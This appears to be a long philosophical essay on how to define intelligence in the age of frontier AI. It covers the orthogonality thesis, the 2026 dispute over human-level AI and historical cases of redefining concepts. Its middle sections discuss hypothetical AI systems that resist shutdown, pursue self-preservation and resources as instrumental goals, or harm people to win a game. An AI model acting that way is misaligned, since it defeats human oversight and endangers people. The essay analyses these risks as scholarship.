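The physicist David Deutsch makes a related argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks people are special because they create explanatory knowledge, and he considers an explanation good when it is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. The ancient Greeks explained winter by the sadness of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A story about another goddess's grievance would have explained winter just as well. The modern explanation, the tilt of the Earth's axis, is harder to alter, and it also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter. Deutsch holds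 that people arrive at such explanations by guessing and then criticizing their guesses, not by extrapolating from observations. If he is right, better prediction alone would not make a machine intelligent.

The mathematics that OpenAI published in October 2026 is a good test of these views. TNW reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that the work includes a result about where the Riemann zeta function cannot be zero and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. If these results on famous subjects are correct, the model has added to human knowledge. But people had formulated both problems, using concepts they had invented. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether it contains an important new idea.

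Évariste Galois developed the concept of a group while studying which equations have solutions of a certain kind, and physicists and chemists now use it for problems he had never heard of. We could look for something similar in the OpenAI manuscripts, such as a new definition that other mathematicians adopt for their own work, though it may take years to find out. Benson-Tilsen could also reply that he expects machines to do best at tasks with clear feedback, such as writing proofs that can be checked. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended research, where feedback was less clear, and the researchers rejected the agents' results.

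However, very few mathematicians have invented a concept as important as the group, so a definition of intelligence that required this would exclude nearly everyone. Ordinary people create much smaller concepts, such as a family's private word for a relative who always arrives late. GPT-6 Astra did something comparable when it invented a shorthand for the objects and rules of each ARC-AGI-3 game. Machines therefore seem able to create concepts, though plausibly they rarely create deep ones that stay useful outside the task at hand.

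In the natural sciences, it can be hard to tell who contributed what. Reuters covered Anthropic's announcement in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (September 2026). But *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, September 2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group already understood what was new about the system, Claude's part may have been fairly small. If the group supplied only data, Claude may have contributed the main idea. A record of what the researchers knew and what they told Claude would be more informative than the announcement.

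### The orthogonality thesis

A person can also reflect on what she wants. The argument that AI could destroy humanity depends in part on whether a highly intelligent machine would do this and change its goals as a result.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis in 2012. It states that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. If the thesis is true, a machine could be far more intelligent than any human and have making paperclips as its only final goal. "More or less" allows for exceptions, such as a highly intelligent agent whose final goal is to be stupid.

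The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then treating it as evidence that AI will probably be hostile.

### Müller and Cannon's argument

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the case for existential risk as follows:

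1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, because Bostrom describes a superintelligence as greatly exceeding human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. If the meaning changes between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

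Suppose "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. People can reflect on their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them. Müller and Cannon would expect that a machine that greatly exceeds people in nearly every domain could too. They conclude that the second premise would then need substantial new arguments.

Now suppose we use instrumental intelligence in both. A chess program is very good at finding means to its end, but it isn't dangerous, because it considers nothing outside the chessboard. To threaten humanity, it would have to see its situation more broadly and realize, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who finds ways to carry out orders, and a general, who has to work out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why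 a machine that can broaden its view like this would stop before considering whether its goal was a good one.

Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary Go program. Supporters of the standard argument assume that the program could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but could not conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. This distinction seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

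They consider two ways to repair the argument. One is to say that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to find out. The other is to say that a machine could know what was right without being motivated to do it. They think supporters of the argument haven't given either assumption the defence it needs. They also accept that a purely instrumental AI could do very serious damage, and that they may be mistaken.

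### Examining a goal and keeping it

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that a superintelligent machine could examine its goals but would usually keep them. Suppose a machine that wants paperclips wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is how many paperclips would result. Switching to ecosystems would almost certainly produce fewer, so the machine keeps its original goal.

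Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The first machine would then change its goal for the sake of paperclips.

Häggström distinguishes being able to consider an idea from accepting it. Greater intelligence makes someone less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. The Go program could likewise consider the idea that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, but it would correctly reject it if "bad" just means "leads to fewer wins at Go".

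This reply refutes the claim that reflecting on goals must lead to better ones. It saves the second premise even for general intelligence, because a machine can examine a goal and still keep it. But it assumes that the machine has a definite final goal and judges everything by it. Häggström admits that people may not have final goals, and nobody has shown that machines trained on human text do. If a machine has several vague and conflicting aims, it may have to work out what its goals are, and then reflection could make a considerable difference.

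He also argues that if the machine switched to protecting ecosystems because that was worthier, its original goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximize them. This is consistent, but it allows him to redescribe any change of final goal as no change at all. Hanson's objection to optimization power also applies here, because an observer who can choose the goal after seeing the behaviour can find one that fits almost any behaviour.

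Moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, is another difficulty, which Häggström doesn't claim to have settled. If "bad" has a meaning independent of the machine's goal, the machine might learn that killing everyone is bad in that sense. Whether it would then care is the question about motivation that Müller and Cannon raised.

### Success without intelligence

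Häggström thinks all intelligence is instrumental, because he can't find any part of it that doesn't serve some goal. In the student thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan argues that intelligence can't be reduced to success at reaching goals. A pupil who solves a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure succeeds without showing any intelligence, and so does a homeowner who makes a lot of money from a rise in local prices they didn't foresee.

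Definitions that require success across many environments can handle these cases fairly easily. The pupil will get stuck when the procedure no longer applies, and the homeowner won't be lucky everywhere. Guan's examples count mainly against inferring intelligence from a single success.

Guan proposes that intelligence comes from a network of motivations that can generate new ones, together with the ability to adapt. This definition focuses on how a mind's wants change, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula takes rewards as given. But Guan's definition is less exact than the formula, and a person who has wanted to cure malaria since childhood isn't less intelligent for keeping that goal.

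### Reflection as a product of optimization

Rationalists take reflection seriously but usually leave it out of the definition of intelligence, and they expect it to result from optimization power. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to look for mistakes in its reasoning, learn better methods and improve its own design, because all of these lead to more paperclips. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro include self-improvement among the instrumental goals that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would have, along with self-preservation and acquiring resources.

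This explains monitoring and the revision of concepts quite well, and it also predicts when a mind should stop reflecting. For example, someone in the path of a bus shouldn't pause to ask whether her concept of a bus is adequate. If intelligence were simply reflection, it would be odd that intelligent people often do better by not reflecting.

The explanation works less well for the lawyer who abandons her career. She might be looking for a better way to achieve some deeper aim, such as happiness. But she may also be unsure what her deepest aims are, and the optimization account doesn't include a method for finding out. Häggström suggests that people may try out different aims because they are confused about their own final goals. A philosopher who defines intelligence as reflection would see this habit as one of the most intelligent things people do.

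The choice also affects what we expect from powerful machines. If reflection is a tool for achieving goals, a machine could become extremely good at improving itself without ever changing its goals. If the ability to question goals is part of intelligence, a machine without it can't be fully intelligent, but refusing to call the machine "superintelligent" doesn't make it any safer. It could still be better than people at science, war and persuasion, and could still harm them. Even a machine with that ability might examine its goals and keep them.

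### The five cases

The chess program isn't intelligent under any sense of reflection. It estimates who is winning, which is a judgement about the position rather than about its own reasoning. It can't revise its concept of a good move between matches, and it never considers whether to play chess.

Natural selection has changed the designs of living things enormously, but without noticing that any of them were inadequate, so someone who defines intelligence as reflection wouldn't call it intelligent. The child who switched from "went" to "goed" and back also changed without noticing an inadequacy, though the child, unlike natural selection, has a mind.

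The woman with the billion dollars may reflect more than she did the day before, though she is no better at it. If she no longer needs her job, she has to decide what she wants to do with her life, a question she may have been too busy to ask.

A pupil may learn a game from one demonstration without reflecting, so we would learn more from watching what she does when a move goes wrong. She is reflecting if she asks whether she has misunderstood the rule, or notices that her plan only works against a careless opponent. If she decides the game is boring and suggests a better one, she has also questioned the goal.

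The frontier language model can check its work and change its plan, so it can monitor its reasoning, at least when it writes that reasoning down. Evidence from slightly older models suggests it may know much less about its internal state than its fluent descriptions imply. It can create small concepts, and mathematicians will have to judge whether it has created any deep ones. It can also discuss at length whether its goals are good, but to find out whether it can really question them, researchers would have to test whether the discussion changes what it does afterwards.

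## When an unexplained fact justifies a new definition

In March 2026, no AI model scored above 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the same minimal interface. Developers closed most of the gap by building better systems, without having to redefine intelligence. A task that machines fail shows a capability gap under a definition, but it gives no reason to think the definition is wrong.

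An explanatory gap is a well-established fact that theories built on a definition have repeatedly failed to explain. The gap can remain even after machines can do the task well. Leon Bergen, a linguist and computer scientist at the University of California San Diego, thinks this has happened with language models. "We do not understand why we were successful", he told Erika Johnson, who writes for the university. Nguyen adds that researchers can predict some things about neural networks, such as that more computing power tends to improve them, but that these patterns hold only in closely related settings. The law of gravity, by contrast, describes both a falling stone and the Moon's orbit.

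Only an explanatory gap bears directly on a definition, and even then the definition may not be at fault. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept Newton's concepts of mass and force, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 found Neptune close to the position they had calculated.

### An argument for redefining

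Someone who wants to redefine intelligence because of an unexplained fact needs four premises:

1. The fact is real, and not an artefact of how researchers measured it.
2. Serious attempts to explain it under the old definition have failed.
3. The new definition explains it and keeps most of what the old one explained.
4. The gain outweighs the confusion that a change of meaning causes.

Facts about machine intelligence often depend on the test. Astra, for example, scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness. Someone who had seen only the lower score might have looked for a deep explanation of a weakness that came mostly from the interface. Researchers can guard against this by varying how they measure and trusting only the findings that hold across those variations.

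It is also hard to know when attempts at explanation have failed for good. After their success with Neptune, astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit was shifting by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. They attributed this to another unseen planet, named it Vulcan, and searched for it for decades, but it didn't exist. Einstein explained the shift in 1915 with a new theory of gravity, in which mass and space meant something different. In 1880, nobody could have known whether Mercury's orbit called for another planet or for new concepts. At most, one can ask whether researchers have carried out the obvious tests.

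A more basic objection is that a definition by itself explains nothing. In a play by Molière, a would-be doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which means a power to put people to sleep. Someone who defines intelligence as learning from few examples, and then says that children learn from few examples because they are intelligent, makes the same mistake. A definition helps only if researchers can use it to state informative laws. Chalmers (2020) argues in *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* that a concept is fruitful when it figures in many interesting and explanatory claims, so its importance derives from theirs. The third premise should therefore say that a theory using the new definition explains the fact.

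Scientists often tolerate a good deal of confusion over words. In *Conceptual Change*, Gouvêa and Brigandt describe research on words such as "gene" and "species", which have several meanings in biology. Biologists can usually tell from context which meaning a colleague intends, and they clarify a word's meaning only when the risk of error becomes serious. One example is "homology", which refers to a similarity inherited from a common ancestor. For a time, some biologists also used it for any two genes with similar sequences, but genes can be similar without sharing an ancestor, and biologists eventually excluded that use.

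A new definition of "intelligence" adds another sense to the word unless people give up an old one. The existing ambiguity already seems harmful enough to be worth reducing. If Müller and Cannon are right, a famous argument about human extinction depends on using the word in two senses.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that "intelligence" evaluates behaviour as well as describing it, as "health" does, so choosing a definition is partly a choice of values. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so caring for an elderly parent without pay doesn't count. The four premises treat explanation as the purpose of a definition, which suits research but not every use of the word "intelligence".

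Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also warn against settling empirical questions by definition. Researchers can investigate whether a machine needs human-like processes to get human-like results. If they make such processes part of the definition of intelligence, they decide in advance that a machine that gets the same results another way isn't intelligent.

### Strawson's charge

In 1963, the philosopher Peter Strawson objected that Carnap's method changes the subject. According to Thomasson's *Conceptual engineering* (2021), Strawson allowed that exact concepts might be useful in science but thought they were irrelevant to philosophical problems about everyday concepts. Suppose a father asks whether his daughter is intelligent because he wants to know whether she would cope at a demanding school. A psychologist who replies that her skill-acquisition efficiency is 1.6 has given an exact answer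 to a different question.

The usual reply to Strawson's charge that a new definition changes the subject is that the new subject may be more worth studying, as it was when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. Chalmers readily accepts the change when the new concept also has a new word. The charge then has little force, because nobody has claimed to be answering the old question.

This reply is good enough for researchers deciding what to study, but it doesn't help someone who establishes a conclusion using the new definition and then announces it as if it used the old one. A company could define intelligence as a high score on its own benchmarks and advertise a machine "more intelligent than a doctor". Patients would take this to mean more than a benchmark score.

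Sometimes, though, the old concept no longer picks out a single subject for a new definition to preserve. Thomasson's example is death. Breathing, heartbeat and brain function used to stop at nearly the same time, so people rarely had to say which of them mattered. With artificial respiration, doctors can keep a body breathing after the brain has stopped, and transplant surgeons need to know whether the patient is dead. Machines raise a similar problem for intelligence because they can have skill without the ability to learn, or the reverse. Everyday usage doesn't settle whether such a machine is intelligent, so someone has to decide.

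### Revisions that only protect a belief

People can also redefine a word to avoid an unwelcome result. The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians did this with a theorem about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. According to the theorem, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2 for every polyhedron. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with diagonal joints where its sides meet has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, which gives 0.

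A mathematician could save Euler's theorem by declaring that a picture frame isn't a polyhedron, a move Lakatos called "monster-barring". Mathematicians did better by asking what the frame had that the cube lacked, which was a hole. For solids like these, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2 minus twice the number of holes. This formula also correctly predicts −2 for a frame with two openings.

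Lakatos later applied a similar standard to scientific theories. A series of revisions is progressive if it predicts new facts and some of the predictions turn out to be right. It is degenerating if each revision only accommodates what critics have already pointed out. The prediction of Neptune was progressive because astronomers found the planet. Nobody could find Vulcan, another predicted planet, so that prediction didn't meet the standard.

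Someone who redefines intelligence as efficient learning should be able to predict something new. They might predict that, of two models with equal benchmark scores, the one that needed less training data will do better on unfamiliar tasks. If researchers compared many such pairs and found no such difference, they would have less reason to adopt the definition.

Nguyen doubts that definitions of intelligence are the core of a research programme in Lakatos's sense, and regards them as lenses that emphasize different aspects of performance. This fairly describes how people currently use them, so Lakatos's standard mostly applies to the theories in which a definition appears. But emphasizing a different aspect of performance is not a good reason to change the meaning of a word if the new definition never leads to a successful theory.

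### Thermometers that disagreed

Temperature is a concept that was successfully redefined. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Instrument makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on their thermometers and divided the space between into equal steps. Thermometers filled with different liquids then agreed at both points but not between them. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer read about 44 and a water thermometer about 26.

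Anyone who trusted one of these thermometers assumed that its liquid expanded evenly as it warmed. To check that assumption, they needed to know the true temperature, which required a thermometer they already trusted.

The Genevan scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid the circularity by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should produce a mixture at 50, and found that mercury thermometers came closest to the expected readings. But he assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature, which he couldn't check either.

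In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed well even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred them.

Regnault had found a better instrument, but he hadn't defined what it measured. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, wanted a definition that didn't depend on any particular substance. He proposed one in 1848 and revised it in the 1850s. It relies on an ideal heat engine, which takes in heat from something hot, turns some of it into work and releases the rest to something cold. In the revised version,

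temperature of hot side ÷ temperature of cold side = heat taken in ÷ heat released

If an ideal engine takes in 400 units of heat and releases 300, the hot side is at 4/3 the temperature of the cold side. The engine turns a quarter of the heat into work, whether it runs on steam, air or anything else.

This case meets all four premises. The disagreement between thermometers was real, because it persisted however carefully people made them. Attempts to find a liquid that expanded evenly had been circular. With Thomson's definition, physicists could work out how unevenly each substance expands, and air turned out to expand so evenly that Regnault's measurements remained nearly correct. The change also caused little confusion, since people didn't need to know about it for everyday tasks such as running a bath.

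It meets Lakatos's standard too. William Thomson relied on a theory of heat engines from which his brother James had predicted, in 1849, that pressure would lower the freezing point of water. William confirmed this by experiment the next year.

But Thomson could define temperature this way only because he had a theory of heat engines. Without that theory, the disagreement would have been a reason to build better thermometers, as Regnault did. Intelligence researchers are closer to Regnault's position, because their tests disagree and they have no theory of learning nearly as broad as the theory of heat engines.

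### The data gap

A language model needs vastly more text than a child hears, and Chollet's definition makes efficient learning central. The gap is real, because it is far too large to come from errors in the estimates, and some of it would probably remain even if only relevant information were counted.

It is too early to say that other definitions have failed to explain this fact. Researchers have not yet run some of the most informative tests of the leading explanations, such as training a very large network on only as many words as a child encounters. An explanation that requires no change of definition could still turn up, just as the discovery of Neptune explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit without a change to Newton's law of gravity.

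Chollet's definition does not explain the gap either. If someone could calculate his formula, it would show how much more efficiently people learn, but not why. Adopting the definition would also mean that most of what a well-educated adult knows no longer counts as part of her intelligence, even though her knowledge explains much of why she is good at her job.

Researchers can avoid confusion by saying "sample efficiency" or "skill-acquisition efficiency" when that is what they mean. The data gap is therefore a good reason to look for a better theory of learning, but so far it does little to justify changing the meaning of "intelligence". The case for a new definition would be much stronger if one theory explained how people learn so efficiently and also explained differences between people and between machines.

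### Uneven performance

Strong models can do tasks that people find hard yet fail at ones that people find easy. Nguyen mentions systems that solve research-level mathematics but rank 9.11 above 9.9. Chen uses this pattern to argue against defining intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems. People who can solve complex problems rarely fail at simple ones, and he asks how that definition could account for machines that solve the complex problems but fail at the simple ones.

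Particular mistakes often disappear in the next model, so a list of them is a poor basis for a definition. The general pattern of uneven ability has lasted longer, but it depends partly on the standard of comparison, because "hard" and "easy" here mean hard and easy for people. Goldfeder and colleagues recall the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation, known as Moravec's paradox, that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the reverse. They attribute this to evolution, which prepared people for walking but not for chess. People's abilities would also look uneven if judged by what is easy for computers.

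The pattern is a serious problem for anyone who puts people and machines on a single scale. If one quantity determined success, a system that solved the hard problems would also solve the easy ones. Tasks probably have a different order of difficulty for machines, but then a machine's position on the human scale no longer indicates which tasks it can do. The pattern is not a problem for Legg and Hutter's formula, which is an average and so allows for success in some environments and failure in others.

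Finding a new definition that explains where the failures occur is harder. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence" leads us to expect odd combinations of strengths and weaknesses, but not any particular combination. An account of training might do better, for instance by identifying tasks for which written text is poor preparation, though researchers could accept such an account under several definitions of intelligence. Uneven performance is a good reason to stop ranking people and machines on one scale, but it doesn't yet favour any single new definition.

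### Moving the goalposts

When a machine passes a test and a sceptic says the test never measured intelligence, supporters of AI often accuse the sceptic of moving the goalposts. In *What is intelligence?*, John Vastola (2025) complains about people who define intelligence as whatever AI can't currently do. He borrows Moravec's image of human abilities as a landscape, where the abilities hardest for machines are the highest ground and rising water represents what machines can do. In a drawing Max Tegmark published in 2017, the dry peaks included art, programming and proving theorems. Vastola thinks the water has at least partly covered all of these.

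Sceptics defend themselves by arguing that a machine can pass a test because the test is bad. In 1979, Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 and could do nothing except play chess. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence had learned that a program could play it that well without being generally intelligent.

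The Turing test is a more recent case. Johnson reports that participants in one such test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged actual humans to be. Researchers already had doubts about the test before this result. In a 2024 article in Communications of the ACM, Jones, who had run an earlier experiment of this kind, said it was unclear what score a chatbot would need to win. Players expected the models to do well, so they were more likely to mistake a person for a convincing machine. Jones thought the test might measure a flexible social intelligence but found it hard to say whether it could identify anything more general.

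Turing may not have meant his test as a final definition. Miłkowski (2022), in *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, reads it as a deliberate revision of the concept and a step towards a theory of thinking in computational terms. On that reading, we would still need to develop the theory after a machine passed the test.

When a sceptic redefines intelligence after a machine passes a test, the new definition may reflect a discovery or be an excuse. We can judge which by asking whether she can name a flaw in the test without citing the machine's success. Chess has such a flaw, because a program that wins at it can't play draughts. The sceptic should also be willing to apply the new standard to people and to say in advance what result would change her mind. Chollet, for example, said before scores rose on ARC-AGI-3 that rapid improvement on it would be real progress.

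*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) is harder to judge in this way. It argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system developers would have to model. It also argues that recent audits of benchmarks undermine the evidence from rising scores. An audit is a good reason to distrust a score, though a faulty question can lower a score as well as raise it. But if AGI is mathematically impossible, no score could show that it has arrived, so the conclusion depends on the mathematical argument and the audits add little.

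### The 2026 dispute over human-level AI

In February 2026, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They were Bergen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, and the philosophers David Danks and Eddy Keming Chen (not the Chen who defines intelligence partly as prediction).

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarizes an argument and quotes its starting point, an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. According to Johnson, the argument doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like design or superhuman ability, since no individual person has all of these.

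They then assess evidence at three levels. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They hold that frontier models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on weaker evidence.

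The San Diego group also reply to several objections. Models invent facts, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Models rarely act unless given a task, but an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first. The group answer the objection that models need far too much data by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year.

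The reply about chess is correct if intelligence is skill. But Chollet would say that the faster learner was probably the more intelligent of the two, and the example gives him no reason to change his mind. In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Elisa Freschi suggests that babies recognize patterns while models learn through sheer quantity of data. This doesn't settle the matter either, because models also recognize patterns, and we still need to explain how babies do it from so little data.

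Another philosopher, Daniel Story, thinks the San Diego group's definition shifts, because the group begins with what humans can do, which includes controlling a body, and then dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. The group could answer that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for the exception. But it would then have to say which human abilities count, and that choice strongly affects the verdict.

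The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that a look-up table like Block's could meet the San Diego group's definition without being intelligent. But Vastola imagines an enormous book that lists the best response to every situation and says the book is obviously intelligent, so Maudlin's intuition is less universal than he supposes. In any case, the San Diego group treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, and it can be good evidence without being conclusive.

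Maudlin's other point is stronger. We infer intelligence from behaviour because intelligence best explains it, but which explanation is best depends on what else we know. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocer's shop, unless we know that people have been making convincing imitations. Similarly, a good essay by a person working alone is better evidence of understanding than the same essay from a machine trained on millions of essays. This doesn't show that the machine lacks understanding, but evaluators need other evidence, such as how it handles unfamiliar problems and what happens inside it.

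*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post replying to the San Diego group, objects to their question more than to their answer. It describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" isn't a definition, because people differ greatly in education, culture and access to tools, and because human competence is adapted to a narrow range of tasks. This is too severe for everyday purposes, since an evaluator can specify a comparison group, as Hendrycks and colleagues did with the well-educated adult. But evaluators who choose different groups can reach opposite verdicts about the same model.

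Most of the dispute is therefore about what counts as intelligence, rather than what the models can do. The San Diego group treat breadth and skill as sufficient, while many of their critics also require efficient learning, independent goals or the right inner workings. More benchmark results won't resolve the disagreement until both sides agree on what the results are supposed to show.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

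The San Diego group assume that humans have general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues deny this and propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks they can't do.

They arrive at this by sorting definitions of AGI along two axes. One is whether the system has to be able to do tasks straight away or only to learn them. The other is scope, which can be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Several of the definitions already discussed fit the scheme roughly as follows:

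| Definition | Do or learn | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Do | Anything computable |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Do | Mental tasks humans can do |
| OpenAI's charter | Do | Important tasks humans can do |
| ARC Prize | Learn | Anything humans can do |
| SAI | Learn | Anything humans can do, and other useful tasks |

The axes help separate disagreements that the word "general" obscures. For example, the San Diego group and ARC Prize both use people as the standard for scope, but they disagree about the other axis, so an expert-level model can meet one definition but not the other.

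Goldfeder and colleagues say that a good definition must be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They prefer to define intelligence by learning rather than by doing, partly because a list of tasks never ends, whereas an evaluator can measure how fast a system learns new ones. But their own definition isn't easy to assess. They leave "utility" undefined, so evaluators who value different tasks will test different things. They also don't say whether to measure speed in hours, examples or computing power. A laboratory that doubled its chips might halve the hours its system needs to learn a task without improving the learning method.

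They also expect specialized systems to outperform general ones. Their slogan is that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds laundry, and their best example is AlphaFold, which achieved dramatic gains by concentrating on protein structure. Training on several tasks can make a system worse at each of them when the tasks are unrelated, but it can help when they have something in common. The current success of broad language models at mathematics suggests that this happens quite often.

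Later evidence has weakened one of their arguments against such models, that errors pile up as a model writes one word at a time. If every step had a 1% chance of an error that ruined the answer, only 37% of 100-step answers would be right, and about one in 23,000 answers with 1,000 steps. But models now complete tasks that take a skilled person many hours, so they must often avoid or correct such errors.

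Goldfeder and colleagues propose SAI because they think "general" is a misleading word for any real system, including a person, not because they need to account for an unexplained fact. Since they coined a new term, they avoid most of Strawson's charge, and researchers can adopt their goal without accepting that human intelligence isn't general.

### Alternatives to redefining

The most conservative response to an unexplained fact is to keep the definition and look for a mechanism. This is the right response to the data gap for now. Its weakness is that it has no fixed stopping point, so people can spend a long time looking for something that doesn't exist, as astronomers did with Vulcan, a planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

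Researchers can also split the concept. Chalmers describes how Block, who considered consciousness a mixture of different things, separated access consciousness (information being available for reasoning and action) from phenomenal consciousness (what an experience is like). Nguyen suggests a separate word for each facet of intelligence, which would split that concept too. Splitting makes uneven performance easier to describe, because people can then say that a model has a lot of one facet and little of another. But they lose the single word, which is convenient when the facets go together, as they mostly do in people.

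Coining a new term, as Goldfeder and colleagues did with "SAI", avoids a dispute over the old one. Chalmers generally favours this for theoretical work and sees no need to abolish the old concept if it is still useful. But he warns that it is hard to get people to use a new word, while an old one brings prestige and an established role. For example, "civil union" lacked the legal and social power of "marriage". If a law or contract refers to "AGI", a researcher who uses "SAI" instead will have little influence on what that term means.

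A simpler option is to drop the word "intelligence" and say what one means. *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”* recommends this, using the example of two people who argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. One means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience of hearing, so once they stop saying "sound", they have nothing left to disagree about. Similarly, "intelligence" could be replaced with "efficient cross-domain optimization". The essay then returns to "intelligence" because it is shorter, and asks readers to remember the longer phrase each time. Readers can't be relied on to do that for long, so the method works better for resolving a particular argument than as a permanent way of writing.

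Avoiding the word "intelligence" would have helped in the 2026 dispute. The San Diego group might have claimed that models perform at expert level in many fields, and their critics might have replied with the compatible claim that models need far more data than people do.

Scientists sometimes let a concept fade without replacing it. Gouvêa and Brigandt give the example of the cortical column, a vertical band of neurons that researchers once considered the building block of the brain's outer layer. The concept turned out to cover things too different from one another, and researchers no longer organize their work around it, although it can still serve as a warning. The concept of intelligence is unlikely to fade soon, because too many people outside science have a use for the word.

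Finally, researchers can leave intelligence undefined. Vastola describes a talk in which the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein compared AI with early flight. The Wright brothers never needed a precise definition of flying. Their machines were unwieldy and couldn't manoeuvre like birds, so people could have argued about whether they really flew, but the flights grew from a few seconds to more than half an hour. Vastola accepts that we can also see AI improving without a definition, but he still wants a working one, because trying to be more precise clarifies what we are looking for.

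The comparison works best when one system is better at everything. The Wrights had two obvious measures of progress, distance and time in the air, which improved together. If one AI model is better at writing proofs and another learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves, an engineer can record both facts without defining intelligence. She needs a definition, or at least a decision about what matters, only when someone asks which model is more intelligent.
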